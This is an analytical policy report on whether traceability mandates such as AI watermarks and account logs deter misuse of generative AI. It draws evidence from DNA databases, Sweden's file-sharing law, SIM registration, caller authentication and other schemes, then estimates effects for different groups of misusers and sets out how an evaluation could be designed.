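When a DNA database helps police catch more offenders, convictions rise even if behaviour stays the same, which makes crime look more common. To separate deterrence from detection, Anker and colleagues used the fact that Danish laboratories needed up to four weeks to process a sample. A database match could not have led police to anyone charged within three weeks of a crime, so any fall in these quick charges must be due to deterrence. They fell by 43% in the first year. Slower charges hardly changed, because deterrence lowered them while better detection raised them.

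From this, the study calculates the elasticity of crime with respect to the chance of detection. Over three years, registration prevented 0.523 crimes per man from a baseline of 1.633, and led police to solve 0.077 more. They normally solved 39.9% of the crimes in question, so

$$\varepsilon = \frac{-0.523/1.633}{(0.077/1.633)/0.399} \approx \frac{-32\%}{12\%} \approx -2.7$$

The chance of detection rose from about 40% to about 45%, and crime fell by about a third. That drop is far larger than the studies of police patrols found, and it weakens Nagin's view that there is little strong evidence that the prospect of being caught later deters crime.

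Applying the elasticity of −2.7 to AI misuse would be a mistake. If better tracing doubled a misuser's chance of getting caught from 1.7% to 3.4%, linear extrapolation would give a 270% fall in misuse, which is impossible. A constant-elasticity curve would give an 85% fall, which is possible but hard to believe when 97 of every 100 fakes would still go unpunished. The Danish men, by contrast, started with around a 40% chance of detection, close to the point at which perceived risk began to deter the young offenders in Loughran and colleagues' study.

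The elasticity is also calculated as if the men judged the change in their risk correctly. If crime dramas had convinced them that DNA solves every crime, they were responding to a perceived increase much larger than five points, and their elasticity with respect to perceived risk would be smaller.

The American results are weaker but cover a longer period. *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime* (Doleac, 2017) compares prisoners released in the year before and the year after database expansions in seven states between 1994 and 2005. For people convicted of serious violent crimes, having to give a DNA sample lowered the chance of a new conviction within five years by 4.5 percentage points, or 17%. For serious property offenders, the reduction was 2.4 points, or 6%, and only marginally significant.

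The raw five-year reconviction rates of the violent offenders were almost identical, at 27.0% before the expansions and 27.5% after. The 17% figure emerges only after adjusting for trends over time and differences between states, so it depends on those adjustments being right. It held up under a range of alternative specifications, and the Danish study, which used a different design, found an effect in the same direction.

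Doleac also compared crime rates across states from 2000 to 2010. The growth of the average database reduced violent crime by between 7% and 45%, and property crime by between 5% and 35%. Those ranges are too wide to show whether the effect was modest or large. Burglary was the only type of crime that did not fall significantly. This may be because police rarely analysed DNA from burglaries, or because new burglars with no profile on file replaced those who had been deterred or imprisoned.

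Offenders knew about the DNA databases because someone took their blood or saliva and, in many cases, told them why. Many tried to avoid giving a sample. Laboratories in some states had large backlogs, so many samples sat in storage and could not be searched. Doleac thinks it extremely unlikely that offenders knew this. An offender whose sample was still in storage would therefore have had as much reason to be afraid as one whose profile was already searchable.

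Offenders could not easily adapt, because people shed skin cells constantly and cleaning a crime scene of DNA takes planning and bleach. Matches between profiles and crime scenes rose steeply after the Danish reform, whereas they would have stalled if offenders had learned to remove their DNA. Burglars have to be physically present, so they have no equivalent of an open-weight model, which people misusing AI can use to avoid a provider's attribution scheme.

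Even so, traceability of this kind works on people the police have already identified. Doleac notes that public sex offender registers, which also track known offenders, have not reduced reoffending, possibly because the stigma makes it harder to return to ordinary life. The closest AI equivalent to a DNA profile would be a service that warned a user after a first abusive request and kept a verified identity on file. A code in every customer's images would apply to a much larger group, most of whom have never had their DNA taken by the police.

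### Sweden's file-sharing law

On April 1, 2009, Sweden introduced a law, known as IPRED after the European directive behind it, that let copyright owners find out who was sharing their music and films. Anyone in a file-sharing network could already see other users' IP addresses. Under the new law, a copyright owner could take an address and evidence of infringement to court, and the court could order the internet provider to name the subscriber. Judges would do this only for people who had uploaded files or downloaded a lot of them. But BitTorrent, the most popular system, makes everyone upload while they download, so most users could be identified.

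*Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010) reports that Swedish internet traffic dropped by 40% overnight when the law took effect. To estimate how much of the fall was due to the law over a longer period, Adermon and Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such reform. The published version of the study, *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014), puts the fall in traffic at 16% over the first six months and the rise in music sales at 36%. The rise in sales suggests that people had stopped taking music for free, rather than finding a way to do it undetected.

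After six months, both effects had almost disappeared. Adermon and Liang think weak enforcement was the likely reason. Five audiobook publishers asked for a name on the day the law took effect, but that case and the ones after it went to appeal. By October 2010, no provider had handed over an identity under the law. The government had expected 400 to 800 cases a year. TorrentFreak (2014), a news site that covers file-sharing, quotes Adermon and Liang's conclusion that convictions seem to be "a necessary ingredient" of long-run success.

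Internet providers adapted to the law, as their customers did. Within weeks, several providers, including Bahnhof and Tele2, announced that they would destroy the logs linking IP addresses to subscribers, which the law did not prohibit. An AI company whose customers dislike being traceable would have the same incentive to destroy its records, unless a law required it to keep them for a set period.

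*Online Piracy, Anonymity and Social Change* (Larsson, Svensson and De Kaminski, 2012) compares three surveys of Swedes aged 15 to 25, each with about 1,000 respondents, taken before the law, six months after it and nearly three years after it. The results suggest that it is too simple to say the law's effect vanished.

| | Early 2009 | October 2009 | Early 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never share files illegally | 22% | 39% | 38% |
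| Share files daily | 11% | 6% | 7% |
| Use an anonymity service | 9% | 10% | 15% |

If the respondents answered honestly, many of the young people who gave up file-sharing in 2009 never went back to it. This fits the traffic data if a small number of heavy users generated most of the traffic and soon returned. It doesn't show that the fear lasted three years, because legal streaming was spreading, and someone who quit out of fear in April might have stayed away because a music subscription was easier. Digital music sales, unlike disc sales, stayed higher after the six months. Swedish police also received more money for file-sharing cases and won a record number of convictions in 2011, under older copyright law. The surveys had no comparison group in Norway or Finland, so they can't separate these explanations.

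The fall in sharing seems to have come from fear rather than a change in attitude. Before the law, respondents felt almost no social pressure to stop sharing, and they felt no more afterwards.

Anonymity services, which hide a user's IP address behind their own, were the obvious way around the law. In the first survey, 61% said they would use one if new legislation made it easier to hold them liable. Six months after such legislation was introduced, 10% were using one. Stated intentions are evidently a poor guide to how many people will switch to a workaround.

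Larsson and Svensson (2010), in *Compliance or Obscurity?*, nevertheless argue that the law led file-sharers to hide their identities. Among people who shared files more than once a week, the proportion using an anonymity service rose from 13.2% to 23.0%, a statistically significant change. But that group had shrunk from 325 respondents to 187, so both percentages represent 43 people. A simpler explanation consistent with these numbers is that frequent sharers without an anonymity service cut back, while those who already had one carried on. The two surveys had different respondents, so some individuals may well have signed up while others stopped. Still, the figures show little sign of a rush to anonymity during the months when fear of the law was greatest.

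Use did grow later, to 15% overall by 2012. Much of the increase came from people who seldom or never shared files and were presumably worried about something else, such as government surveillance.

### SIM card registration

Many governments require people to show identification before activating a prepaid SIM card, so a threatening call or fraudulent text can be traced through its phone number to the name registered for the card.

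The usual verdict is that mandatory SIM registration has not reduced crime. GSMA (2013), the trade association for mobile operators, found no evidence that it had, and its *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) repeated the finding. Operators have to pay for registration and lose customers who can't produce documents, so their association has a reason to be sceptical. But the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute with no such interest, also sees no evidence that registration lowers crime or helps to detect it.

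"No evidence" is weaker than it sounds, because nobody seems to have compared similar places or people with and without SIM card registration, as Anker and colleagues did for DNA. There are only the experiences of individual countries, which are discouraging.

Mexico introduced registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later. According to GSMA, as quoted by the civil liberties group Statewatch, Mexico repealed it because an official assessment concluded that the policy had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted.

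In the Philippines, SIM registration seemed to work for a few months. According to Inquirer's *Text scam complaints drop since implementation of SIM registration law* (2023), the telecoms regulator said in March 2023 that complaints about text scams had fallen from 1,500 a day to 100, before the registration deadline had passed. In May, The Philippine Star (2023) reported that a minister had admitted text scams were rising. Scammers had exploited the law by texting people that their SIM was not properly registered, with a link to a fake registration site that collected their personal data.

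Vera Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation, reports that complaints to the regulator later passed 45,000. The regulator conceded that registration was no "silver bullet" (Inquirer's *SIM registration ‘not silver bullet’ vs text scams*), even though giving false details carries up to two years in prison. ABS-CBN's *DICT to work with telcos to improve SIM registration law* reports 351,699 scam calls in the first quarter of 2025, more than three times as many as a year earlier. None of these numbers measures crime directly, because they also depend on how many people report scams and how well scam calls are detected. But if registration had a strong lasting effect, it would be odd for all the later figures to suggest the opposite.

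Nigeria went further than most countries and linked SIM cards to national identity numbers, largely to stop kidnappers from negotiating ransoms on anonymous phones. The programme began in December 2020 and covered every active SIM by September 2024. In January 2024, Biometric Update reported that Isa Pantami, who had introduced the policy as a minister, was disappointed that the security agencies were not using the register. He knew of three kidnapping investigations in which it had helped. The Nigerian newspaper Leadership thinks that the completed register made it much easier to identify the people behind ransom calls, but that the criminals then adapted.

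The simplest adaptation is to pay someone else to register the card. This costs little, and the name on file is real but belongs to the wrong person. Extra checks at registration don't help much if the card changes hands afterwards.

### Caller authentication

American robocallers could once display any number they liked, such as one from the victim's town. A system called STIR/SHAKEN was meant to end this. The phone company where a call starts attaches a cryptographic signature and a grade for how well it knows the caller. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it is passing on a call from elsewhere. The company at the other end checks the signature. Large US phone companies had to adopt the system by the end of June 2021, and smaller ones followed over the next two years.

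The number of robocalls has changed little. YouMail, a company that makes call-blocking software, estimated about 58.5 billion in 2019, 50.5 billion in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals include pharmacy reminders and other calls that people want, so they could hide a fall in fraud. There is also no comparison group, so the total might have grown without the signatures. But the totals show no sign of a large deterrent effect.

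The reasons for this are familiar. Older parts of the telephone network can't carry the signature, so it is lost on the way, much as an image loses its signed metadata when someone takes a screenshot. The signature identifies only a phone company, so finding the caller takes a further request to that company. A careless company can also vouch for callers it hasn't checked.

One of the best-known AI fakes shows both the system's weakness and its usefulness. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The phone company Lingo Telecom had given the calls an A rating, although the displayed number belonged to someone else. Investigators still traced the calls back through the phone companies to Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had commissioned them. The Federal Communications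 Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges. The case got this far because it involved a president and an election, and few robocalls receive such attention.

The FCC has put most of its effort into phone companies. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 of them from its register, which bars other phone companies from accepting their calls. This can stop calls without deterring the callers, who can look for another company.

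### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, large South Korean websites had to verify people's identities before letting them post. Users could still post under a nickname, but the site knew who they were, and the police or an injured party could find out. The rule first applied to sites with more than 300,000 visitors a day, and in 2009 the threshold fell to 100,000.

The law went further than any AI provenance mandate by making everybody on those sites traceable to a person. Its effect on abuse seems to have been small. By one widely reported official count, malicious comments made up about 14% of the total in 2007 and fell by only about one percentage point the following year. A 2012 study by Daegon Cho, Soodong Kim and Alessandro Acquisti compared comments from before and after the rule and found a statistically significant reduction in abusive language overall. Both findings can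 be true, since even a small change can be statistically significant in a large enough sample. A comparison over time also can't rule out stricter moderation or a change in topics as the cause.

Avoiding the rule took no skill, because foreign websites didn't have to follow it. When the rule came to cover YouTube's Korean version in 2009, Google switched off uploads and comments there, but Koreans could keep posting by changing their country setting.

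Meanwhile, the websites had collected huge amounts of identity data. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of around 50 million people.

The Constitutional Court struck the rule down unanimously in August 2012. It accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim, but found that illegal posts had not meaningfully declined and that users had moved to foreign sites. It weighed that uncertain benefit against the loss of anonymous speech for everyone and the danger of leaks. A law requiring AI services to verify their customers could face the same objection, and its defenders would have to show a larger benefit than was shown for this rule.

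### Plagiarism-detection software

A plagiarism checker compares an essay with websites, publications and earlier student work. Classroom experiments have not consistently found that this deters plagiarism, even though the student's name is already on the essay, which should make traceability as likely to deter misuse here as anywhere.

Bear Braumoeller and Brian Gaines reported in *Actions Do Speak Louder than Words* (2001) that telling political science students not to plagiarise, in writing and in person, made almost no difference. Plagiarism dropped sharply once the students knew that software would check their papers. Robert Youmans did not find this deterrent effect in *Does the adoption of plagiarism-detection software in higher education reduce plagiarism?* (2011). Students who had been told that the checker Turnitin would scan their work plagiarised about as much as students who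 had not been told.

These were small studies in particular courses, so chance could explain some of the disagreement. The software's novelty might explain more. In 2001, few students had met such software, and a professor who used it must have seemed unusually determined. By 2011, it was routine, and students had had time to learn what a checker flags and how often anyone acts on it. Many students who copied may also not have realised they were doing anything wrong.

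A larger randomised trial supports that last possibility. In *Rational Ignorance in Education* (2012), Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob assigned some classes at a selective American college to a short online tutorial about plagiarism. The tutorial substantially reduced copying, with the largest effect among students with lower admission test scores. Survey answers suggested the students had learned what plagiarism was and had not become more afraid of getting caught. This fits the Australian warning trials, in which a message about the law worked at least as well as one about tracing.

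### Which features went with lasting effects

| Scheme | Did the trace reach a person? | Was it hard to avoid? | Did sanctions follow? | Did people know? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA databases | Yes, if already registered | Yes | Often | Yes, they gave the sample | Large at first, weaker but still present after three years in Denmark; smaller over five years in the US |
| Swedish file-sharing law | To a subscriber, through a court | No | Almost never at first | Yes, after heavy publicity | Large, but gone from traffic after six months |
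| SIM registration | To the registered holder | No | Rarely | Yes | No lasting reduction found |
| Caller authentication | To a phone company | No | Occasionally | Probably, among professional callers | No clear reduction |
| Korean real-name rule | Yes | No, foreign sites were exempt | Sometimes | Yes | Small reduction in abuse |
| Plagiarism software | Yes | Partly, by rewording | Depended on the teacher | When teachers told them | Large in one experiment, none in another |

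The public was aware of nearly all of these schemes, including those that failed, so awareness alone can't produce a lasting effect. It does seem to be enough for a quick one. Swedes stopped sharing files before any court had ruled, and Philippine complaints fell before registration was complete. Both schemes would have looked successful if they had been evaluated only over the first three months.

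Being able to identify a person wasn't enough either. Korean websites held verified identities and SIM registers held names, but anyone who wanted to avoid being identified could post on foreign websites or use a SIM card registered to someone else. DNA databases linked names to a trace that was very hard to avoid leaving, and police were willing to act on it. Only their effect clearly lasted for years.

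Only one example supports this pattern. Because the DNA databases were both hard to avoid and well enforced, they can't show which of those mattered more, or whether a scheme needs both. They also differed from the other schemes in that they targeted known offenders, dealt with crimes that police already took seriously, and were by far the best studied. A careful study of SIM registration might find an effect that the complaint figures miss. The six schemes come from different countries and decades and were chosen partly because somebody had written about them, so they can suggest what to look for but can't establish a rule.

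The Swedish case helps a little because it can be compared over time. The law, the technology and the means of avoiding it were much the same in April 2009 as in October, but by October people had learned that nobody had been named. The lack of sanctions therefore explains the fading traffic effect better than ease of avoidance does, particularly since few people had taken up anonymity services by then.

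Current AI marking most resembles caller authentication. In both, a signal identifies the company that handled the content, outsiders have to ask that company who its customer was, and the signal can disappear in transit. AI marking is also weaker in one respect, because a fake can come from an open-weight model with no company behind it, whereas a phone call always has to enter the network somewhere. On this comparison, there is little reason to expect today's watermarks to deter organised fraudsters, who are often similar to robocallers and sometimes are robocallers themselves.

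The file-sharers of 2009 are a better comparison for impulsive users. They were mostly young, saw little wrong with file-sharing, and used whatever was convenient. AI companies' logs also put misusers in much the same position as those internet subscribers. The Swedish experience suggests that a well-publicised warning about those logs could make many casual users stop within days, without any new watermark. They might start again if they didn't hear of anyone getting caught in the following six months.

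## Calculating the likely effect for each group of misusers

The earlier schemes suggest that traceability may deter casual users but mostly won't deter professionals. How much misuse it would prevent depends on which tools each group uses, how many people get around the marks, and how many of the rest are deterred. The calculation below combines these factors. All of its inputs are assumptions, and some have very little evidence behind them.

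### The formula

For each group,

$$\text{fall in misuse} = \text{coverage} \times \text{retention} \times \text{response}$$

Coverage is the share of the group's misuse that comes from covered tools. Retention is the share of that misuse committed by people who neither evade the mark nor move to another tool. Response is the fall in misuse among the people who can still be traced.

Suppose a group makes 1,000 harmful fakes a year. With 80% coverage, 800 of them come from covered tools. With 80% retention, the makers of 640 of those remain traceable. With a 20% response, these people make 128 fewer fakes, so the group's misuse falls by 12.8%.

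The formula assumes that everyone who evades or moves makes as many fakes as before. Some will give up in the process, perhaps because the other tool costs money, so the formula may slightly underestimate the effect. Coverage also has to describe the situation before tracing begins. Otherwise, someone who left a service for fear of being traced would lower both coverage and retention, and the calculation would count that departure twice.

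### Coverage

The best evidence on impulsive users comes from the wave of Grok images in January 2026. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, which found that Grok's account on X was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, while five other leading sites averaged 79. Even if each of those sites averaged 79, Grok made 94% of the total. xAI's image tool was also a covered tool, but only barely, since *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) found a mark only in its images' metadata.

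But that week was exceptional, and Grok has changed since. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* cites researchers who told WIRED that newer filters appear to have reduced the undressing of real people. Some users may have gone to nudification sites instead. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that these tools charge as little as $1 an image and that mainstream social media platforms had sent them more than 5.7 million visits.

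Young people seem to find such tools easily. In a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 by the child safety group Thorn, 71% of those who had made deepfake nudes of others had found the technology on social media and 53% through a search engine (Education Week, 2025). Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) describes these makers as a limited sample. Coverage of 80% for impulsive users therefore fits January 2026 better than today, and anything from 40% to 90% is plausible.

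Committed makers use covered tools less. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to remove child sexual abuse material, reads the forums where offenders discuss their methods. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source models "the tool of choice" for people who generate this material. Some forums ban members who try to make it with cloud services such as Grok, because the provider might identify them. But the offenders on these forums are probably the most careful ones. Terry Harwood allegedly used Grok for ten weeks, and people who make sexual deepfakes of adults may worry less about the police. Coverage of 30% allows for both the careful makers and the less careful ones.

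The figures of 40% for fraudsters and 50% for state-backed operators are closer to guesses. Mainstream coverage is probably growing. *Watermarks Without Verification* reports that about 190 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the EU's code on marking by August 2, 2026. According to *Watermarking* (2026), in July the European Commission judged the code adequate for meeting the marking duty. This gives companies a good reason to follow the code, but it gives none to a business that sells voice clones to scammers.

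### Retention

Few casual users may bother to evade tracing. After Sweden's file-sharing law, far fewer young people hid their IP addresses than had said they would. This supports a high figure for impulsive users, such as 80%. But changing websites takes less effort than setting up an anonymity service, so the range should go down to about 50%.

X provided a partial test on January 8 or 9, 2026, when it limited image creation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers, whose card details it held. One target, the commentator Ashley St. Clair, told Nolan that many of the accounts attacking her already belonged to verified users. They had attacked her from accounts that X could probably trace to them, which suggests high retention but also a weak response to being identifiable. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, doubted that card details would help find offenders, because people can give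 false information and use temporary payment methods.

The forum bans that IWF describes suggest that committed makers who worry about tracing mostly choose another tool, so 30% seems reasonable for them. The calculation uses 20% for both fraudsters and state-backed operators, because fraudsters routinely use other people's identities and state-backed operators can pay people to write.

### Response

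Durlauf and Nagin conclude from studies of police numbers that a 10% increase in police presence is associated with about 3% less crime. If tracing doubled the chance of getting caught, and people reacted to this as they do to extra police, offending would fall by about 19%. This is only a rough check on the size of the effect, because watermarking is very different from police patrols.

The Australian warning trials offer a closer comparison. The warning about tracing reduced attempts to enter by three in ten, but the interruption itself may explain part of that. After the least effective warning, 62% still went ahead, compared with 51% after the warning about tracing. If any warning would have worked as well as the least effective one, the mention of tracing accounts only for the fall from 62% to 51%, a relative reduction of 18%. CrimeSolutions notes that the researchers advertised to men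 aged 18 to 30, so the result may not apply to a 14-year-old.

The fall in Swedish internet traffic after the file-sharing law gives a third figure, 16%. A response of 20% for impulsive users is close to all three numbers. Their agreement is partly luck, because they measure different things. The true response could be anywhere from 2% to 35%.

There is also good reason to use different figures for different groups. Durlauf and Nagin describe experiments in which police had to arrest domestic violence suspects. Arrest seemed to deter higher-status suspects from reoffending, but made lower-status suspects more violent. Nobody has measured how the other three groups of AI misusers respond to attribution. The calculation uses 10% for committed makers, some of whom ignore warnings, 5% for fraudsters, who treat the risk as a business cost, and 2% for state-backed operators, whose governments protect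 them.

### The worked estimate

| Group | Coverage | Retention | Response | Fall in misuse | Share of incidents | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive users | 80% | 80% | 20% | 12.8% | 50% | 15% |
| Committed deepfake makers | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0.9% | 30% | 35% |
| Organised fraudsters | 40% | 20% | 5% | 0.4% | 15% | 40% |
| State-backed operators | 50% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% | 5% | 10% |

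An incident here is one harmful output. Weighting each group's fall by its share of incidents gives

$$0.50 \times 12.8 + 0.30 \times 0.9 + 0.15 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.2 \approx 6.7\%$$

or about 7%. Weighting by harm gives

$$0.15 \times 12.8 + 0.35 \times 0.9 + 0.40 \times 0.4 + 0.10 \times 0.2 \approx 2.4\%$$

The totals differ because tracing mainly deters impulsive users, who cause half the incidents in this example but only 15% of the harm. These users account for 95% of the reduction in incidents. Fraudsters cause 40% of the harm and hardly respond to tracing.

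The shares are assumptions too, and the shares of harm also depend on a moral judgement. The two columns imply that an average fraudster's output does about nine times as much harm as an average impulsive user's. A reader who thinks a fake nude of a classmate does more harm than this ratio implies would give impulsive users a larger share of the harm, which would bring the second total closer to the first. If every incident were equally harmful, both totals would be 7%.

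Nobody has counted incidents across all four groups. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, while the MrDeepFakes site held 43,000 videos at its peak. A video takes more work than a picture, but the comparison shows how quickly impulsive users can dominate a count. If impulsive users caused 80% of incidents and the other groups kept their relative sizes, the first total would be 10.4%. It would be 3.5% if they caused only 23%.

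### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one feature of the scheme at a time.

| Change | New inputs | Fall in incidents | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As above | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| The mark reaches only the service | Response falls to a fifth of its value in every group | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| A visible notice before generation | Response of impulsive users rises to 30% | 9.9% | 3.4% |
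| Prompt action on reports | Response rises to 25% for impulsive users, 20% for committed makers and 10% for fraudsters | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Wider use of open-weight models | Coverage halves in every group | 3.4% | 1.2% |

Removing the link to an account changes the total most. The major services' watermarks have no such link, so the effect of current marking is probably closer to 1% of incidents than to 7%.

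A visible notice reduces incidents the most. The 30% response is the full effect from the tracing trial, so using it assumes that the notice keeps working on people who have seen it many times. The notice might also remind users that other tools exist. If it lowered retention among impulsive users from 80% to 53%, the gain would disappear.

Prompt action prevents fewer incidents than the notice, but about the same amount of harm, because it also affects some committed makers and fraudsters. It may matter more than the table shows, since it could also stop the effect from fading. If impulsive users responded for six months and then went back to their old habits, as Sweden's heavy file-sharers seem to have done, their response would average 10% over the year. Incidents would then fall by 3.5% instead of 6.7%.

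Open-weight models reduce the total effect in proportion to the misuse they draw away from covered tools. Most nudification sites probably have little information about their customers to give the police. Of the 163 sites that appeared accessible from the UK in April 2026, ISD found only two that checked that users were adults.

This ranking depends on how large a change each row assumes. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, halving any one of them in every group halves the total. A fairer comparison varies each input for impulsive users across its plausible range and leaves everything else alone:

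- Coverage from 40% to 90% gives a fall in incidents of 3.5% to 7.5%.
- Retention from 50% to 90% gives 4.3% to 7.5%.
- Response from 2% to 35% gives 1.0% to 11.5%.

Response is the least certain of the three, so better evidence about how impulsive users react would improve the estimate most.

### Common errors

The 99.72% detection rate in Google's test is the chance of finding a mark when someone checks a marked file. People sometimes treat a detector's accuracy as the chance of getting caught, but that chance was 1.7% in the illustrative six-link chain, nearly 60 times lower. Using 99.72% in a deterrence model would make almost any scheme appear highly effective.

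Counting displaced misuse as prevented can be just as misleading. With the inputs above, only 30% of committed makers' marked fakes come from people who stay exposed, and those people make 10% fewer. Detectable fakes would therefore fall by 73%, although only 3% would have been prevented. A company that looked only at its own service could truthfully report the 73% fall.

Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly after X limited Grok's image feature to paying users. Most users had lost access, so the drop isn't evidence that having to give card details deterred people. Grok's separate app and website also still let people make sexual images in private, so some of the misuse may have moved to where researchers couldn't count it.

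A model can also go wrong by assuming that offenders know the real risk. Durlauf and Nagin report that most people overestimate the risk of punishment, and that many exaggerate small probabilities especially. A scheme that raises the true chance of punishment from 0.5% to 1% might therefore cause more fear than the increase justifies, or none if nobody hears about it. A model has to estimate offenders' response from evidence about how people behave rather than from the true odds.

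### Low, central and high estimates

The table shows coverage, retention and response in that order for each group, with the same shares of incidents and harm as before.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive users | 40%, 50%, 2% | 80%, 80%, 20% | 90%, 90%, 35% |
| Committed deepfake makers | 10%, 10%, 2% | 30%, 30%, 10% | 50%, 50%, 20% |
| Organised fraudsters | 20%, 10%, 1% | 40%, 20%, 5% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
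| State-backed operators | 30%, 10%, 0% | 50%, 20%, 2% | 70%, 30%, 5% |
| **Fall in incidents** | **0.2%** | **6.7%** | **16%** |
| **Fall in harm** | **0.1%** | **2.4%** | **6.8%** |

The low estimate assumes that marks identify only the service, that much of the impulsive misuse has moved to nudification sites, and that users soon notice that nobody faces consequences. All three could be true even if the watermark works as designed.

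The central estimate applies only if providers can link most outputs to an account, through a user-level watermark or their logs, and the public knows they can. Schools, employers and police would also need to act often enough to keep the effect from fading. There is little sign that they do, so the central estimate is for a better scheme than the one that exists.

The high estimate adds a quick response to most reports and a notice that users see before they generate anything risky. It also assumes that unmarked tools become harder to find, for instance because search engines and app stores stop listing nudification services. Even then, 84% of incidents and 93% of the harm would remain.

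The low and high columns set every input at one end of its range. That is unlikely if the inputs are independent, but they could be correlated. A government that ignores reports of deepfakes may also ignore sites that sell deepfakes, which would lower both response and coverage.

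## How to test whether a mandate has deterred anyone

The estimates above range from a 0.2% to a 16% fall in incidents, and only measurement can narrow that range. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no completed or ongoing evaluation of whether an AI marking law has reduced misuse.

### What researchers have studied so far

China's labelling rules have been in force the longest. Qian (2026), in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, reviews their first ten months and finds that AI services mostly label their output, while unlabelled videos still circulate and tools for removing labels are easy to buy. One government campaign cleared 960,000 pieces of problematic content in two months, but the social network Rednote alone receives over nine million posts a day. These figures describe compliance and enforcement, but they can't show a fall in harmful fakes because nobody counted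 how many people made before the rules. Qian thinks repeated campaigns discourage offenders, but doesn't measure this.

For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) checked posts in Europe on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August. They found 43 deepfakes by searching for topics such as war and elections, and 14 of them (33%) carried a platform's AI label. The labelling rate is useful for measuring how often viewers get a warning, but it doesn't show whether anyone decided against making a deepfake.

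Some researchers have drawn conclusions about deterrence without comparing offending over time. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed ten countries and found that people in countries with specific laws still reported offending. The researchers took this as a sign that the laws were inadequate. But even if a law had prevented a third of all offences, a survey would still find many offenders.

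### Why counts of reports mislead

The CyberTipline's count of reports involving generative AI is easily mistaken for a measure of misuse. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites the count's rise from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 as part of a surge in misuse after image generators improved. The count then reached 485,000 in the first half of 2025, and the New York Times reported that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet.

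Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon filed 380,000 of those reports after scanning its AI training data for known abuse images. None of them concerned AI-generated material, so at least 78% of the "AI" reports involved no AI-generated abuse images. Amazon had also set its matching threshold so loosely that many of the files were probably not abuse material. The reporting form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for very different reasons.

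The total for 2025 was 1.5 million. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, about 182,000 of these, or 12%, concerned offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI abuse material. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) adds that another 133,000 contained too little information to show how anyone had used AI.

A marking law that began in January 2025 would have appeared to cause a 22-fold increase in reports. If Amazon now stopped sending reports of this kind, the annual total would fall by almost three-quarters, and a law that began in 2026 could wrongly appear to have caused the drop.

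Laws can also directly raise the number of recorded cases. In 2024 the United States began requiring online services to report child sex trafficking, and their reports of it rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, which NCMEC attributes to the new requirement. A marking law could have a similar effect, because marks make fakes easier to recognise. Suppose people make 1,000 fakes a year and investigators recognise 10% of them as AI, which gives 100 recorded cases. If a law cuts the number of fakes to 900 but raises recognition to 15%, investigators will record 135 cases, a 35% increase even though misuse fell by 10%.

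Changes in the share of posts that platforms label are also hard to interpret. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a larger share of labelled posts among recent uploads, which they say could reflect more AI content, better detection, more honest users or a mixture of these. On YouTube, the labelled share jumped in the third quarter of 2026, soon after the platform introduced a new detection system.

Dividing cases of misuse by the number of AI users helps account for growth in use but can introduce another error. If a service doubles its users and none of the new users misuse it, misuse per user halves even though the number of victims stays the same.

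### Comparing places and services with different start dates

A better test compares the change where a mandate applies with the change where it doesn't:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{mandate}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{no mandate}}$$

Adermon and Liang used this approach when they compared Sweden with Norway and Finland. The AI mandates began on different dates, and the EU gave older systems four extra months, so researchers could compare services as well as countries. The comparison would measure the mandate's total effect on the chosen outcome, whether from fear, publicity or anything else, but only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

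Anthropic marks text from its new models everywhere, so its American customers can't serve as an unmarked comparison group for its European ones. OpenAI's text watermark is more useful for this comparison because ChatGPT applies it only in the EU. New criminal laws and stricter filters can also arrive at about the same time as a mandate, which makes the mandate's effect hard to isolate. Researchers should therefore record when each service began marking, and date each fake by when someone made it, since it may not surface until months later.

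Displacement makes the comparison worse, because it changes the outcome in both groups. If countries A and B each have 100 offences and a law moves ten from A to B, A falls to 90 and B rises to 110. The formula gives an effect of −20, although the total hasn't changed. HKUST (2017) describes a study by Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang, who found that an international treaty on cybercrime deterred attacks on countries that had joined but displaced some to countries that had not. They could detect this because they had records of attacks from 106 countries. An evaluation of an AI mandate would likewise need data on the places and tools misusers might move to.

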